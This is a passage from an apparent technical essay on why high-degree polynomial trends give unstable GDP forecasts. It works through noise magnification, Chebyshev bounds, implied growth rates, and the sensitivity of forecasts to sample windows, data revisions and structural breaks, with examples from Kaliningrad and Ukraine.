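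The squares of all the binomial coefficients of order n add up to C(2n, n), the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. One of those coefficients, equal to 1, belongs to the forecast year, so

h = C(2n, n) − 1.

For seven years the weights are 1, −7, 21, −35, 35, −21 and 7. Their squares add up to 3,431, so the error multiplier is the square root of that, 58.6. With that multiplier, noise of about 3% of output is enough to explain why the degree-6 curve for Kaliningrad missed 2017 by 565 thousand roubles per person.

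When a polynomial fits every observation exactly, adding more years of data makes its forecasts worse, because its degree has to rise with the number of years. Each added year multiplies the forecast's variance by nearly 4 and its standard error by nearly 2. With 15 years of data, the standard error multiplier is about 12,500, so next year's GDP forecast for the €50 billion region has a standard error of about €12.5 trillion.

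### Chebyshev polynomials and the best placing of observations

So far the errors have come from least squares applied to evenly spaced years. A limit from approximation theory shows how little a different method or choice of dates could change. To state it, we rescale time so that the sample window runs from −1 to 1. For the years 2000 to 2024, the year 2012 becomes 0, 2024 becomes 1 and 2030 becomes 1.5. The limit concerns how large a polynomial can be at 1.5 if it stays between −1 and 1 inside the window.

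The Chebyshev polynomials give the answer. The one of degree d, written T_d, swings between −1 and 1 inside the window and touches those limits d + 1 times. Outside the window it is the fastest-growing of all polynomials of its degree that stay within the band. The sixth is

T₆(x) = 32x⁶ − 48x⁴ + 18x² − 1,

and at 1.5 it equals 161. The values at 1.5 for degrees 1 to 5 are 1.5, 3.5, 9, 23.5 and 61.5, so at this distance each extra degree multiplies the possible excursion by about 2.6.

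For the €50 billion region, two degree-6 trends could stay within €250 million of each other from 2000 to 2024 and still be €40 billion apart in 2030. With 25 annual figures, each with €1 billion of noise, an analyst could not reliably distinguish the two trends.

Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, link this growth to the forecast variance. For any set of observed years, h is the largest value of p(t₀)²/Σp(tᵢ)² over all polynomials p of the fitted degree. The variance is therefore large when some polynomial is small in every observed year and large in the forecast year. The Chebyshev polynomial T_d never exceeds 1 in absolute value inside the window, so its sum of squares over n observations is at most n. Therefore h is at least T_d(x₀)²/n for any choice of dates within the window, where x₀ now stands for the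 forecast date on the rescaled axis.

Hoel and Levine showed in 1964 that a forecaster who could choose the observation dates would reach this bound. The best plan puts all the observations at the d + 1 dates where the Chebyshev polynomial reaches its extreme values within the window, in proportions that depend on the forecast date. For a cubic fitted to 15 observations over a 15-year window and a forecast five years past its end, the plan puts about five observations at the end of the window, six three-quarters of the way through, three a quarter of the way through and one at the start. This reduces the error multiplier from 6.0 to 4.0. For a degree-6 polynomial, the multiplier falls from 163 to about 116.

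A statistical office can't measure GDP five times in one year with independent errors, so the plan isn't practical for a regional series. But it does show that spacing observations evenly causes only a modest part of the error. More frequent data would not make up for a high degree either. At 1.5, moving from a cubic to a quartic raises the bound on the standard error by a factor of 2.6, and offsetting that takes nearly seven times as many observations within the same window. Quarterly figures supply only four times as many as annual ones, and their errors are hardly independent.

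Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965), in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*, extended the result to Chebyshev systems, which are families of curves that share a key property of polynomials. Levine, in *A Problem in Minimax Variance Polynomial Extrapolation*, found that under this plan the variance inside the window is largest at −1, the end furthest from the forecast.

### How far a smooth trend can be extrapolated

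The trend in a series such as GDP may be a smooth curve that a polynomial only approximates. Demanet and Townsend (2016) studied this case in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*. They assume equally spaced samples between −1 and 1, each with an error no larger than ε, from a function that is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals an infinite sum of powers. A number ρ, greater than 1, measures how smooth the function is. They ask how far beyond 1 the function can be extrapolated.

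The answer is a definite but short distance. Extrapolation is possible up to

x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2,

and given enough samples, the error before that point is proportional to a power of ε, apart from slowly varying factors. At the edge of the data the power is 1, so the forecast is about as accurate as the samples. It falls steadily to 0 at the outer limit, where the samples no longer constrain the function at all. The function 1/(1 + x²), a smooth hump, has ρ = 2.41 and an outer limit of 1.41. On a window from 2000 to 2024, that limit falls at the end of the 2020s. At 1.2, between two and three years past the data, the power is already down to 0.29, which would turn an error of 2% into one of about 32%, before constant factors that make it larger.

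Demanet and Townsend reach this accuracy with an ordinary least-squares polynomial, provided its degree is low. Raising the degree reduces the approximation error but increases the error from noise exponentially, and the best degree balances the two. They also cap the degree at ½√N, where N is one less than the number of samples, to keep the fit stable. This cap allows a quadratic for 25 yearly figures and a line for 15. They say that the factor of ½ is conservative and that degrees up to 2√N behave similarly in practice, so a cubic may still be stable for series of these lengths. Noise also limits the degree: with errors of 2%, the best degree for the hump-shaped function is about 4, regardless of the number of samples.

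They also prove that, when samples are plentiful, no other procedure can do better in general. They construct a function that stays within ε of zero throughout the window and then departs from zero as fast as their error bound allows. Since the samples are consistent with both this function and zero, every method must be badly wrong about one of them. Splines and ratios of polynomials have the same problem, because the data do not determine how the trend continues. Forecasters can resolve this only by assuming more about the trend than smoothness.

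In the version of the theorem with bounded errors, collecting more samples stops helping beyond a certain number, whereas independent random errors average out at the rate 1/√N. A regional price index that is wrong in the same direction for several years resembles the bounded case more than the random one. The theorem also depends on ρ, which nobody knows for a regional economy. A factory closure or a change of accounting method can put a kink in the series, and a function with a kink is not analytic.

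*Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) shows that an analyst can extrapolate some functions, such as the exponential, arbitrarily far, but only when the error in the data, ε, is very small. GDP statistics are far less precise than that.

### Oscillation, rounding and magnification

The magnification of noise has different causes and cures from Runge's phenomenon and computer arithmetic errors, two real problems that people often blame for bad polynomial forecasts.

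Runge's phenomenon, which caused the huge swings in Trefethen's example, occurs within the range of the data, even without noise. Carl Runge's example was 1/(1 + 25x²), which has a single peak of height 1. A degree-10 polynomial through 11 equally spaced points on the curve misses it by as much as 1.9 near the ends, and a degree-20 polynomial through 21 points misses by nearly 60. Demanet and Townsend give bounds on the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which a polynomial through all the points can magnify errors within the range. The constant is between about 7,300 and 5.6 million for 25 equally spaced points, but at most about 3 for 25 Chebyshev points, which are crowded towards the ends.

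A low degree also prevents the oscillation. A cubic fitted to 25 years of data has too few bends to swing between the observations, but its error multiplier five years ahead is 2.7. Its forecast can therefore be poor even without Runge's phenomenon.

The condition number of a fit is the factor by which small relative errors in the inputs, such as rounding errors, can grow in the calculated coefficients. For a cubic in the calendar years 2000 to 2024, it is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a program that uses the raw powers may return coefficients with no correct digits. Numbering the years from −12 to 12 cuts the condition number to about 1,100, and dividing those numbers by 12 cuts it to about 8. Pollock warns that renumbering is not always enough and recommends replacing the plain powers with orthogonal polynomials, which are combinations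 of powers chosen so that the products of any two add up to zero over the observed years. These remove the near-duplication between columns of powers that makes the equations hard to solve.

Centring the years or using orthogonal polynomials does not reduce the magnification of noise. Every cubic in t is also a cubic in t − 2012, so least squares gives the same fitted curve. In exact arithmetic the forecast and h do not change, and the same is true with orthogonal polynomials. An analyst can therefore check for rounding error by centring the years and seeing whether the forecast changes. If it does not, but a 1% change in one GDP figure moves it a long way, the cause is magnification, and the remedies are a lower degree, a shorter horizon or a longer window.

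### Why the stated intervals are usually too narrow

Statistical software uses σ²(1 + h) to draw prediction intervals. It estimates σ² by s² = S/(n − p), where S is the sum of squared gaps and p is the number of coefficients. The interval is the forecast plus or minus a multiple of s√(1 + h). For 95% coverage, the multiple comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. For the cubic with 15 years of data, the multiple is 2.2, so five years ahead the interval extends about €13 billion on either side of the forecast. With a perfect fit, S and n − p are both zero, so the formula gives no interval.

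These intervals, though wide, describe a favourable case, because the formula assumes that the true trend is a polynomial of the fitted degree and continues unchanged past the forecast origin. It includes no allowance for bias, and Cowden noted that his study left "other sources of danger" aside. If the analyst tried several degrees and kept the one with the closest fit, s is also likely to be too small, because the search favours curves that fit some of the noise. The formula also assumes that the noise is independent. When errors persist from one year to the next, as they usually do in GDP, both s and h tend to understate the uncertainty.

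Output per head in Kaliningrad was 659.7 thousand roubles in 2021. A straight line fitted to the seven figures for 2010 to 2016 gives a 95% interval for 2021 of 486 to 642 thousand, which narrowly misses the outcome. The quadratic's interval, 438 to 984 thousand, contains the outcome but is too wide to guide a budget. The cubic's interval runs from about 920 to 2,170 thousand. Its forecast is so far off that the interval excludes the outcome even with a multiplier of 32.

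## What a polynomial implies about future growth

An analyst who extrapolates a polynomial is assuming something about how the economy will grow, even if the data are noise-free. The assumption is easy to miss because it may hardly affect the curve within the sample. To find it, the analyst can calculate the yearly growth the curve implies and compare that with how economies have grown in the past.

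### The highest power takes over

Far from the middle of the observed range, the term with the highest power of t becomes larger than all the others, and the sign of its coefficient determines whether the curve rises or falls without limit. Suppose a region has data for 2000 to 2024, and let t be the number of years from 2012. The line 100 + 2t describes an economy that grows by two units a year. Adding or subtracting 0.002t³ changes the line's values by at most 3.5 units within the observed range.

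| Year | 100 + 2t | 100 + 2t + 0.002t³ | 100 + 2t − 0.002t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 124 | 127.5 | 120.5 |
| 2034 | 144 | 165.3 | 122.7 |
| 2044 | 164 | 229.5 | 98.5 |
| 2054 | 184 | 332.2 | 35.8 |
| 2064 | 204 | 485.2 | −77.2 |

The cubic term is about 3% of the line's value in 2024 and 15% in 2034, and it exceeds the line's value by 2058. If the cubic term is negative, projected output peaks in 2030 and falls below zero by 2058, even though output rose in every year of the sample.

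### Implied growth rates

Take a polynomial of degree d in the level of GDP, with a positive coefficient k on the highest power. For large t, its value is close to kt^d and its slope, the yearly increase, is close to dkt^(d−1). Dividing the slope by the value gives the growth rate:

growth ≈ dkt^(d−1)/(kt^d) = d/t.

Percentage growth therefore eventually falls towards zero, whatever the degree. A cubic's growth rate is about 3% when t is 100 and 1.5% when t is 200. But growth can rise for decades first. On the rising cubic in the table, it increases from 2% in 2012 to 2.2% in 2024 and peaks at 3.8% in the late 2050s, so a 20-year forecast would show growth rising throughout. If the leading coefficient is negative, the curve eventually falls below zero.

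Polynomials in the logarithm of GDP behave differently. For a quadratic,

ln y = a + bt + ct²,

the logarithm rises by b + c(2t + 1) between year t and year t + 1. This rise is approximately the growth rate, and it changes by 2c every year. If c is 0.001, growth gains 0.2 percentage points a year and 6 points in 30 years. An economy that starts at 2% growth reaches 8%, and its GDP multiplies by 4.5 over the 30 years, compared with 1.8 at constant growth. If c is −0.001, growth stops after ten years and reaches −4% after 30, when GDP is 26% below its starting level.

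With a cubic term kt³ in the logarithm, the yearly change in growth itself changes by 6k a year. If k is 0.0001 and growth starts at 2% with no initial acceleration, growth is about 5% after ten years and 29% after 30. Percentage growth eventually levels off with a polynomial in the level, but never with a quadratic or cubic in the logarithm.

Calculating the growth that a fitted curve implies is a quick way to check it. The cubic for Kaliningrad, fitted to the level of output per head from 2010 to 2016, implies growth of 24% in 2017 and between 29% and 32% in each of the next four years. Output per head grew by an average of 12.6% a year in the sample, at current prices. A forecaster could have rejected the cubic in 2016 by comparing these rates. Actual growth over the following five years averaged 9.2%.

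### Whether acceleration lasts

Extrapolating a quadratic in the logarithm with a positive c means forecasting that growth will keep accelerating. Even fast growth without further acceleration seldom lasts. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, calculated the growth of real GDP per head by decade for up to 142 countries, using the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts. The correlation between countries' growth in one decade and in the next was between 0.24 and 0.36. For decades separated by two others, it was 0.15 in one comparison and −0.02 in the other.

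They also regressed each decade's growth on that of the decade before. The coefficient would be 1 if differences in growth persisted completely and 0 if past growth were no guide. Most of their estimates were between 0.2 and 0.4, so a country that had grown three percentage points faster than average could expect to grow about one point faster than average in the next decade. Past growth explained at most 13% of the variation in later growth.

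Their correlations also allow a rough test of acceleration itself. The average correlation is 0.33 for adjacent decades and 0.19 for decades with one between them. If growth rates vary equally across countries in every decade, the correlation between one change in growth and the next is

(2 × 0.33 − 1 − 0.19)/(2 − 2 × 0.33) ≈ −0.4.

Countries whose growth rose from one decade to the next therefore tended to see it fall afterwards. Part of this pattern is mechanical because a single unusually good decade produces a rise and then a fall, but forecasters have to allow for such decades too. If every country followed its own quadratic in the logarithm, its growth would change by the same amount every decade, and the correlation between successive changes would be 1.

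Pritchett and Summers also list 28 episodes in which a country grew by more than 6% a year. Their median length was nine years, only one more than the minimum the dating method allowed. Seven were still under way when the data ended. Of the other 21, only two were followed by faster growth, in Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991. Median growth after an episode was 2.1%, close to the world average. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years.

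China is the main counterexample. Its growth accelerated in 1977 and again in 1991, and it stayed above 6% for 33 years up to 2010, when the data end. A curve with rising growth would have fit China's economy for a long time, but a forecaster in 1980 would have needed a reason to expect China's path rather than Brazil's.

Simple extrapolation can do well when growth is already close to the international average. Pritchett and Summers extended Denmark's growth of 1.9% a year from the First World War to 2010 and came within 1.3% of actual GDP per head. Because Danish growth had been near the average, extrapolating it gave nearly the same forecast as assuming a return to the average. Professional forecasters may also expect too much persistence. In the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014 to 2018, the coefficient on past growth was 0.48, compared with 0.26 for actual growth over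 a comparable earlier period.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

Even if growth returns to its average, that average could be a constant percentage or a constant amount each year. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for. Economists usually assume that it grows exponentially, by a constant percentage, but Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that it grows additively, by a constant amount.

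In one test, he fitted the additive and exponential models to US data for 1947 to 1983 and forecast the years to 2019. They fitted the earlier years about equally well, but the exponential forecast was much too high. He then made repeated forecasts over 1890 to 2019, each time estimating the trend from earlier years and giving recent ones more weight. Ten years ahead, the RMSE was 8.6% of average productivity for the additive model and 10.7% for the exponential one. Twenty years ahead, the figures were 14.5% and 20.9%. The additive model also had the smaller ten-year error in each of the 23 countries he tested.

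When productivity grows additively, GDP grows faster than a straight line because firms add capital as productivity rises. In Philippon's model, output per hour eventually grows in proportion to productivity raised to a power of about 1.4 or 1.5. By the d/t rule, the growth rate of output per hour tends to about 1.5/t, between 1/t for a line and 2/t for a quadratic. A quadratic fits US GDP per head since 1890 slightly better than an exponential, with an R² about 1% higher. Philippon does not rely on this difference, since the fit shows only that GDP per head curves upwards, as both of his models predict.

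He finds that over longer periods the yearly amount does change, but rarely. US productivity, set to 1 in 1890, rose by 0.017 a year until about 1933 and by 0.057 a year afterwards. British data suggest earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. A polynomial is smooth, so one fitted across such a break represents a single increase in growth as a gradual acceleration, and then extrapolates that acceleration.

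Replies to Philippon mostly concern the long run and the statistics. In *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a blogger at The Roots of Progress finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but objects that growth over several centuries is clearly faster than linear. Philippon's breaks can accommodate this, but he does not explain their size and treats their timing as random. *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises him for not reporting how probable the data are under each model. A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* argues that the linear model fits recent data better mainly because of its assumptions about errors, rather than its assumption about growth.

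Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, answer part of the statistical criticism. They score each model by the probability it assigned, ten years in advance, to the productivity that followed. They give the additive model an initial weight of only 10%. US data up to 1960 do not settle the matter, but by 2022 the weight is close to 100%. The result holds when they allow the exponential model two breaks and the additive model only one. The additive model's ten-year RMSE is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model. Its error is also smaller in 22 of 23 countries; the exception is Greece in their table but Ireland in their text. The evidence for China is ambiguous. This is a stronger test than Philippon's original one, but it is not an independent replication because he is a co-author.

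For GDP per head, the evidence is less settled. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, compared only two shapes, constant and exponentially growing yearly increases, in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. Using the Akaike criterion, they selected constant increases for 11 countries, but for only four when the sample ended in 2007, before the financial crisis. They used this in-sample criterion because the crisis would have dominated a test on the latest years.

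*Real GDP per capita since 1870* (2012) tests for a quadratic term. If GDP per head is a quadratic function of time, with coefficient c on the squared term, its yearly increase changes by 2c each year, so a line fitted to the increases has a slope of 2c. In the biggest developed economies, this slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero both before 1940 and after 1950, except in Australia after 1950. *Real GDP per capita* (2021) also argues for constant yearly increases. These results do not rule out a gentle curve, such as the one Philippon's model predicts, because noise in the increases could hide it. The average increase differed about tenfold between the two periods, so a single quadratic fitted to both would have a large c even though neither period shows steady acceleration.

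### Catch-up, industrialisation and ageing

Growth trends in real economies do change, for reasons economists understand fairly well. A poor region can adopt methods that richer ones already use, so it grows faster until it has caught up. Industrialisation raises output per worker as people move from farms to factories. Ageing slows growth by reducing the share of people who work. A straight line fitted through such a change will miss it. In Philippon's data, the euro area's productivity rose each year by 3.7% of the 1947 US level up to 1990, but by 1.6% afterwards. Japan's yearly increase fell from 2.9% to 1.2% of the same level, while the US increase rose slightly.

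A quadratic can describe a bend like this over a limited period, and it may forecast better than a line for a year or two ahead. But a quadratic keeps bending indefinitely, whereas the processes that cause real bends eventually end. The productivity gap closes, few workers remain on farms, and the working-age share cannot fall below zero.

A quadratic fitted to slowing catch-up growth can wrongly predict a decline. According to the World Bank's *Global Productivity*, most studies find that economies close between 1% and 3% of the productivity gap each year. At 2%, half the gap disappears in 35 years. Consider a region that starts at half the productivity of the leaders and closes 2% of the gap, measured in logarithms, each year. Catching up adds 1.4 percentage points to its annual growth at first, 0.7 points after 35 years and 0.35 after 70. The extra growth shrinks but never becomes negative.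 A quadratic fitted to the logarithm of the region's relative productivity over the first 25 years follows the slowdown closely. But extra growth on the fitted curve falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero about 63 years after the start and then turns negative, which would mean the region was falling behind again.

### Curves that level off

The logistic curve is a common alternative for growth that slows as it approaches a limit:

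y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

K is the ceiling, m is the year output reaches half that ceiling, and r is the growth rate when output is still tiny. At output y, the growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so it falls towards zero as output nears the ceiling and never goes below zero.

Near its midpoint, a logistic curve looks almost exactly like a cubic. Writing x for r(t − m), the first terms of its expansion are

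y ≈ K(1/2 + x/4 − x³/48).

If r is 0.1, the cubic differs from the logistic by less than 0.2% of the ceiling K for ten years on either side of the midpoint. An analyst with 21 yearly GDP figures from that period could not tell the two curves apart. But the cubic peaks at 83% of the ceiling 20 years after the midpoint and falls to zero by year 42, when the logistic has reached 98.5% of the ceiling.

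The logistic avoids this collapse, but its ceiling is hard to estimate early. When output is far below K, the curve is nearly exponential, and a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives almost the same values. For example, one logistic curve has a ceiling of 500 and an r of 0.06, and another has a ceiling of 1,000 and an r of 0.0573. Both start at 20 and reach 79 after 25 years, differing by at most about 1.1% in between. They reach 228 and 263 after 50 years, and 472 and 862 after 100 years.

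With yearly noise of 2%, these two curves would be hard to tell apart using only the first 25 years of data. The ceiling becomes easier to estimate once growth has slowed substantially, but by then the forecaster has less need for the curve to predict the slowdown. A new technology or industry can also raise a regional economy's ceiling. Someone who uses a logistic curve early therefore has to justify the ceiling with evidence from outside the series, such as the productivity of the regions this one is catching up with.

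## How the choice of years changes the forecast

The growth forecast from a polynomial depends on the years used to fit it. Moving the sample window by one year, or correcting one figure inside it, can change the forecast from a boom to a collapse. The effect is small for a straight line and grows quickly with the degree.

### Forecast weights

A line fitted to three values shows where the weights in a least-squares forecast come from. Let t run from −1 to 1. The line's height in the middle year is the average of the three values, and its slope is (y₃ − y₁)/2. The next year is t = 2, so the forecast is

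(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/3 + 2 × (y₃ − y₁)/2 = (4y₃ + y₂ − 2y₁)/3.

Raising the latest value by 1 raises the forecast by 1.33. Raising the earliest value by 1 lowers the forecast by 0.67, because it makes past growth look slower. The weights on all the values add up to 1, so adding 1 to every value adds 1 to the forecast.

The University of York's *Weights for fitting polynomial trends* gives such weights for degrees 1 to 5, following tables that Cowden published in 1962. The table below applies them to a forecast for 2017 from the seven years 2010 to 2016. The last row shows the weights for a perfect fit.

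| Degree | 2016 | 2015 | 2014 | 2013 | 2012 | 2011 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.43 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2.29 | −0.57 | −1.14 | −0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 3.57 | −3.57 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 1 | −2.14 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5.14 | −9.86 | 7.14 | 2.14 | −6.86 | 4.14 | −0.86 |
| 6 | 7 | −21 | 35 | −35 | 21 | −7 | 1 |

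In the straight-line forecast, the weights decline evenly from the latest year to the earliest. With a cubic, higher output in 2014 or 2015 lowers the forecast for 2017, which makes little economic sense. With degree 6, each rouble added to the 2013 figure lowers the 2017 forecast by 35 roubles. A 1% correction to Kaliningrad's output per head in 2013 would move the line's forecast for 2017 by 0.4 thousand roubles and the degree-6 forecast by 101 thousand. In the degree-6 forecast for 2021, the weight on 2013 is −5,775.

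### The dispute over extreme weights

Economists have argued about such weights in regression discontinuity, a method for estimating the effect of a rule that applies only on one side of a threshold. Suppose schools hold back pupils whose test scores fall below a cut-off. A researcher fits one curve to the later results of pupils below the cut-off and another to those of pupils above it. The gap between the curves at the cut-off is taken as the effect of being held back, so each curve must be accurate at the edge of its data.

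Gelman and Imbens (2019), in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, argue against fitting a high-degree polynomial to all the data in such designs. They say the estimates are noisy, change with the degree, and have confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. In a comment with the same title, Albada (2025) replies that the extreme weights these fits give some observations usually contribute little to the estimate, because they arise where observations are sparse. Albada also finds that the recommended alternative, a line or quadratic fitted near the threshold, can produce too many false positives. Gelman and Imbens (2026) reply in *Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity* that the results depend on context, but they still call fifth-degree polynomials "particularly troublesome".

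Albada's defence does not apply to a yearly GDP series. Each year supplies one observation, so a weight of −35 falls on one of only seven figures, without many ordinary observations to outweigh it. A forecast also extends beyond the data, where errors grow quickly. According to the University of York tables, the standard error of a cubic curve fitted to seven values triples between the last observed year and the next.

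### Three windows on Kaliningrad

The Kaliningrad forecasts above used only data from 2010–2016. Output per head was 451 thousand roubles in 2017 and 494.1 thousand in 2018, and with these figures an analyst could also have fitted the seven-year windows 2011–2017 and 2012–2018. The table gives the resulting forecasts for 2021, when actual output per head was 659.7 thousand roubles.

| Degree | 2010–2016 | 2011–2017 | 2012–2018 |
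|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 564 | 578 | 604 |
| 2 | 711 | 733 | 672 |
| 3 | 1,544 | 553 | 439 |
| 4 | 594 | −1,008 | 644 |

Across the windows, the linear forecasts vary by 40 thousand roubles, the quadratic by 61 thousand, the cubic by about 1,100 thousand and the quartic by about 1,650 thousand. The quartic forecast is close to the actual output when fitted to two of the windows, but negative when fitted to the window between them.

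The cubic changed so much because its leading coefficient changed sign. In the 2010–2016 window, growth sped up towards the end and the coefficient on t³ was 1.8. In 2017 output per head rose by only 26, and the coefficient in the 2011–2017 window was −0.6. The weight on the 2016 figure in the cubic's forecast for 2021 also changed, from 17.2 to −7.5, when 2016 became the second-latest year. In the line's forecast, that weight fell from 1 to 0.64.

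The quadratic's slight upward bend improved the 2021 forecast from all three windows. The quadratic missed by 51, 73 and 12, whereas the line missed by 96, 82 and 56. The choice of 2021 as the target also matters, because output per head rose by 24% that year, after 2.5% in 2020, and the jump brought the series closer to curves that had been running too high. Over all years from the forecast origin to 2022, the line has the lower RMSE from every window (53 against 73, 47 against 96, and 37 against 54).

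Even a straight-line fit depends somewhat on the years chosen. Карлов and Мнацаканян fitted lines to six successive seven-year windows, and the slope ranged from 32 to 42 thousand roubles a year. Their one-year-ahead forecasts were off by 4.9% on average, with the largest error, 11%, in the forecast for 2021.

### Data revisions

A forecast can change even if the window stays the same, because statistical offices replace early estimates as fuller reports arrive. According to Latvia's official statistics portal, short-term reports had shown strong growth in construction in 2023, but companies' annual reports did not confirm it. The office also corrected errors in its algorithms for estimating retail trade. Bulgaria's preliminary GDP figure for 2023 was the sum of the four quarters, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *After data update, Bulgaria's GDP for 2023 has increased*. A regular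 revision of five years of data then raised growth from 1.8% to 1.9%, and the next such benchmark revision is due in 2029.

Revisions to GDP figures are often about 1% or less. Ukraine's statisticians raised their estimate of nominal GDP for 2022 from 5.191 trillion hryvnias to 5.239 trillion, according to Interfax's *Ukrainian State Statistics Service improves 2022 GDP decline estimate to 28.8%*. For 2014, the older series in Minfin's *Gross domestic product of Ukraine* has 1.567 trillion, 1.3% less than the 1.587 trillion in the current accounts.

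A 1% revision to Kaliningrad's 2016 figure would move the line's forecast for 2021 by about 4 thousand roubles, but the cubic's by 73 thousand. The latest years usually carry large weights in the forecast, and they are also the years statisticians are most likely to revise. A longer series reduces these weights, but the difference between degrees remains. With 19 years of data, the latest year's weight in a forecast one year ahead is 0.21 for a line, 0.84 for a cubic and 1.89 for a polynomial of degree 5.

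A revision that raises every year's value by the same percentage does little harm, because the forecast rises by that percentage too. A revision to only the latest years changes the shape of the series, and the polynomial extrapolates the new shape.

### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in a series' level or growth, caused for example by a war, the closure of a region's largest factory, or a change in what the statistics cover. A polynomial fitted across a sudden drop in level or jump in growth smooths it into a bend and then extrapolates that bend.

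The weights show how much a break in the series distorts the forecast. If a closure permanently removes €5 billion of output from the region with a GDP of €50 billion and 15 years of data, a good forecast should fall by €5 billion at every horizon. The table shows how much the forecast five years ahead actually changes, in billions of euros.

| Degree | Closure affects the last 2 years | Closure affects the last 7 years |
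|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | −8.3 |
| 2 | −10.7 | −9.8 |
| 3 | −25.2 | +7.8 |

After a recent closure, the cubic extends the loss into a collapse that removes half of the region's output. If the closure is seven years old, the same cubic raises the forecast, because output has levelled off since the fall and the curve extends this into an upturn. The straight line is also wrong, but by at most €3.3 billion.

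### Ukraine's nominal trend and the war

A forecast for Ukraine shows how a nominal series can conceal a break. Beridze, Buhra and Bondarenko (2025), in *Modeling of Gross Regional Product Forecast*, fitted a quadratic to the country's total gross regional product for 2005 to 2021. In millions of hryvnias, their trend is

20,657.88k² − 55,768.83k + 692,172.42,

where k is 0 in 2005. They modelled the deviations from this curve separately, from their own past values, and combined the two parts into forecasts with 50% and 95% limits. They concluded that gross regional product could keep growing after 2021. Their article appeared three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, when official figures for 2022 and 2023 were already available.

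The table compares the trend alone with official GDP, in trillions of hryvnias. The nominal and real figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the State Statistics Service of Ukraine's *National Accounts of Ukraine* (2024). The later nominal figures are preliminary estimates from the Service's *The preliminary estimate of the GDP for 2023 was made* (2024) and Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s real GDP grew 1.8% in 2025*. The later real figures are calculated from growth rates of 5.5% for 2023, 3.2% for 2024 and 1.8% for 2025, as cited in Butko's *On the Quality and Prospects of Ukraine’s Economic Growth* (2026).

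| Year | Quadratic trend | Nominal GDP | Real GDP (2021 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.09 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 2022 | 5.71 | 5.24 | 3.88 |
| 2023 | 6.38 | 6.54 | 4.10 |
| 2025 | 7.84 | 8.93 | 4.30 |

The trend's forecast of nominal GDP is 9% too high for 2022 and only 2% too low for 2023, because inflation offset much of the fall in real output. Real GDP fell by 28.8% in 2022. The National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU Comment on Change in Real GDP in 2022*, written when the estimate was still 29.1%, calls the fall the deepest in the country's history and attributes it to the war and its consequences, including occupation, destroyed factories, blocked ports and mass migration. Nominal GDP fell by just 3.9% that year because prices rose by 34.9%. Interfax's *Ukraine's GDP grew 5.3% in 2023* reports that prices rose by another 18.5% in 2023, which brought nominal GDP back to the trend while real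 output was still a quarter below its 2021 level.

Nominal and real GDP had already moved in opposite directions within the sample. Real GDP fell by 6.6% in 2014 and 9.8% in 2015, according to the State Statistics Service of Ukraine's *Валовий внутрішній продукт у І–ІV кварталах 2021 року й у 2021 році* (2022), while nominal GDP rose by 8% and 25%. Between 2010 and 2021, nominal GDP grew fivefold, but real GDP ended 0.6% lower than it started. For those years, the rising quadratic therefore describes the price level and contains almost no information about output.

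A quadratic fitted to real GDP for 2010 to 2021 gives 5.53 trillion hryvnias for 2022, which is 42% too high. No curve fitted to earlier data, real or nominal, could have accounted for the invasion. The nominal trend had a smaller error because inflation happened to offset most of the lost output.

The real series also has breaks in definition. All the figures exclude Crimea, those from 2014 also exclude occupied parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and those for 2022 exclude further occupied territory and some areas where there was fighting. Many businesses did not have to report during the war, so the 2022 figures were incomplete. The State Statistics Service of Ukraine (2026) says it resumed publishing key indicators in 2025, after a gap of nearly four years, once the law again required businesses to report.

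Adding the first year after a break to the window does not solve the problem. When fitted to real GDP for 2010 to 2022, a line forecasts 4.57 trillion hryvnias for 2025, a quadratic 4.17 trillion and a cubic 2.41 trillion. The actual figure was 4.30 trillion. The cubic forecast is so low because the curve extends a single year's collapse into a steepening decline.

### Long windows and short windows

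A longer window makes a forecast steadier, but not enough to make up for a high degree. In the University of York tables, the value one year ahead of a cubic fitted to 19 years has a standard error of 1.13 times the yearly noise, compared with 0.85 for a line fitted to seven years. A longer window is also more likely to contain a recession, a change of definition or a war.

Extending the last Kaliningrad window back to 2010, to cover nine years, changes the forecasts for 2021 from 604 to 587 for the line, from 672 to 655 for the quadratic, from 439 to 673 for the cubic and from 644 to 171 for the quartic. The longer window makes the cubic forecast nearly correct and the quartic forecast far too low, and an analyst in 2018 could not have known that either would happen.

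Nielsen (2017), in *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories*, rejects higher-order polynomials for forecasting because their parameters depend strongly on the range of the data. He recommends fitting a simple function, ideally a straight line, to growth rates. But if the growth rate is linear in time, the logarithm of GDP is quadratic, so part of the problem remains.

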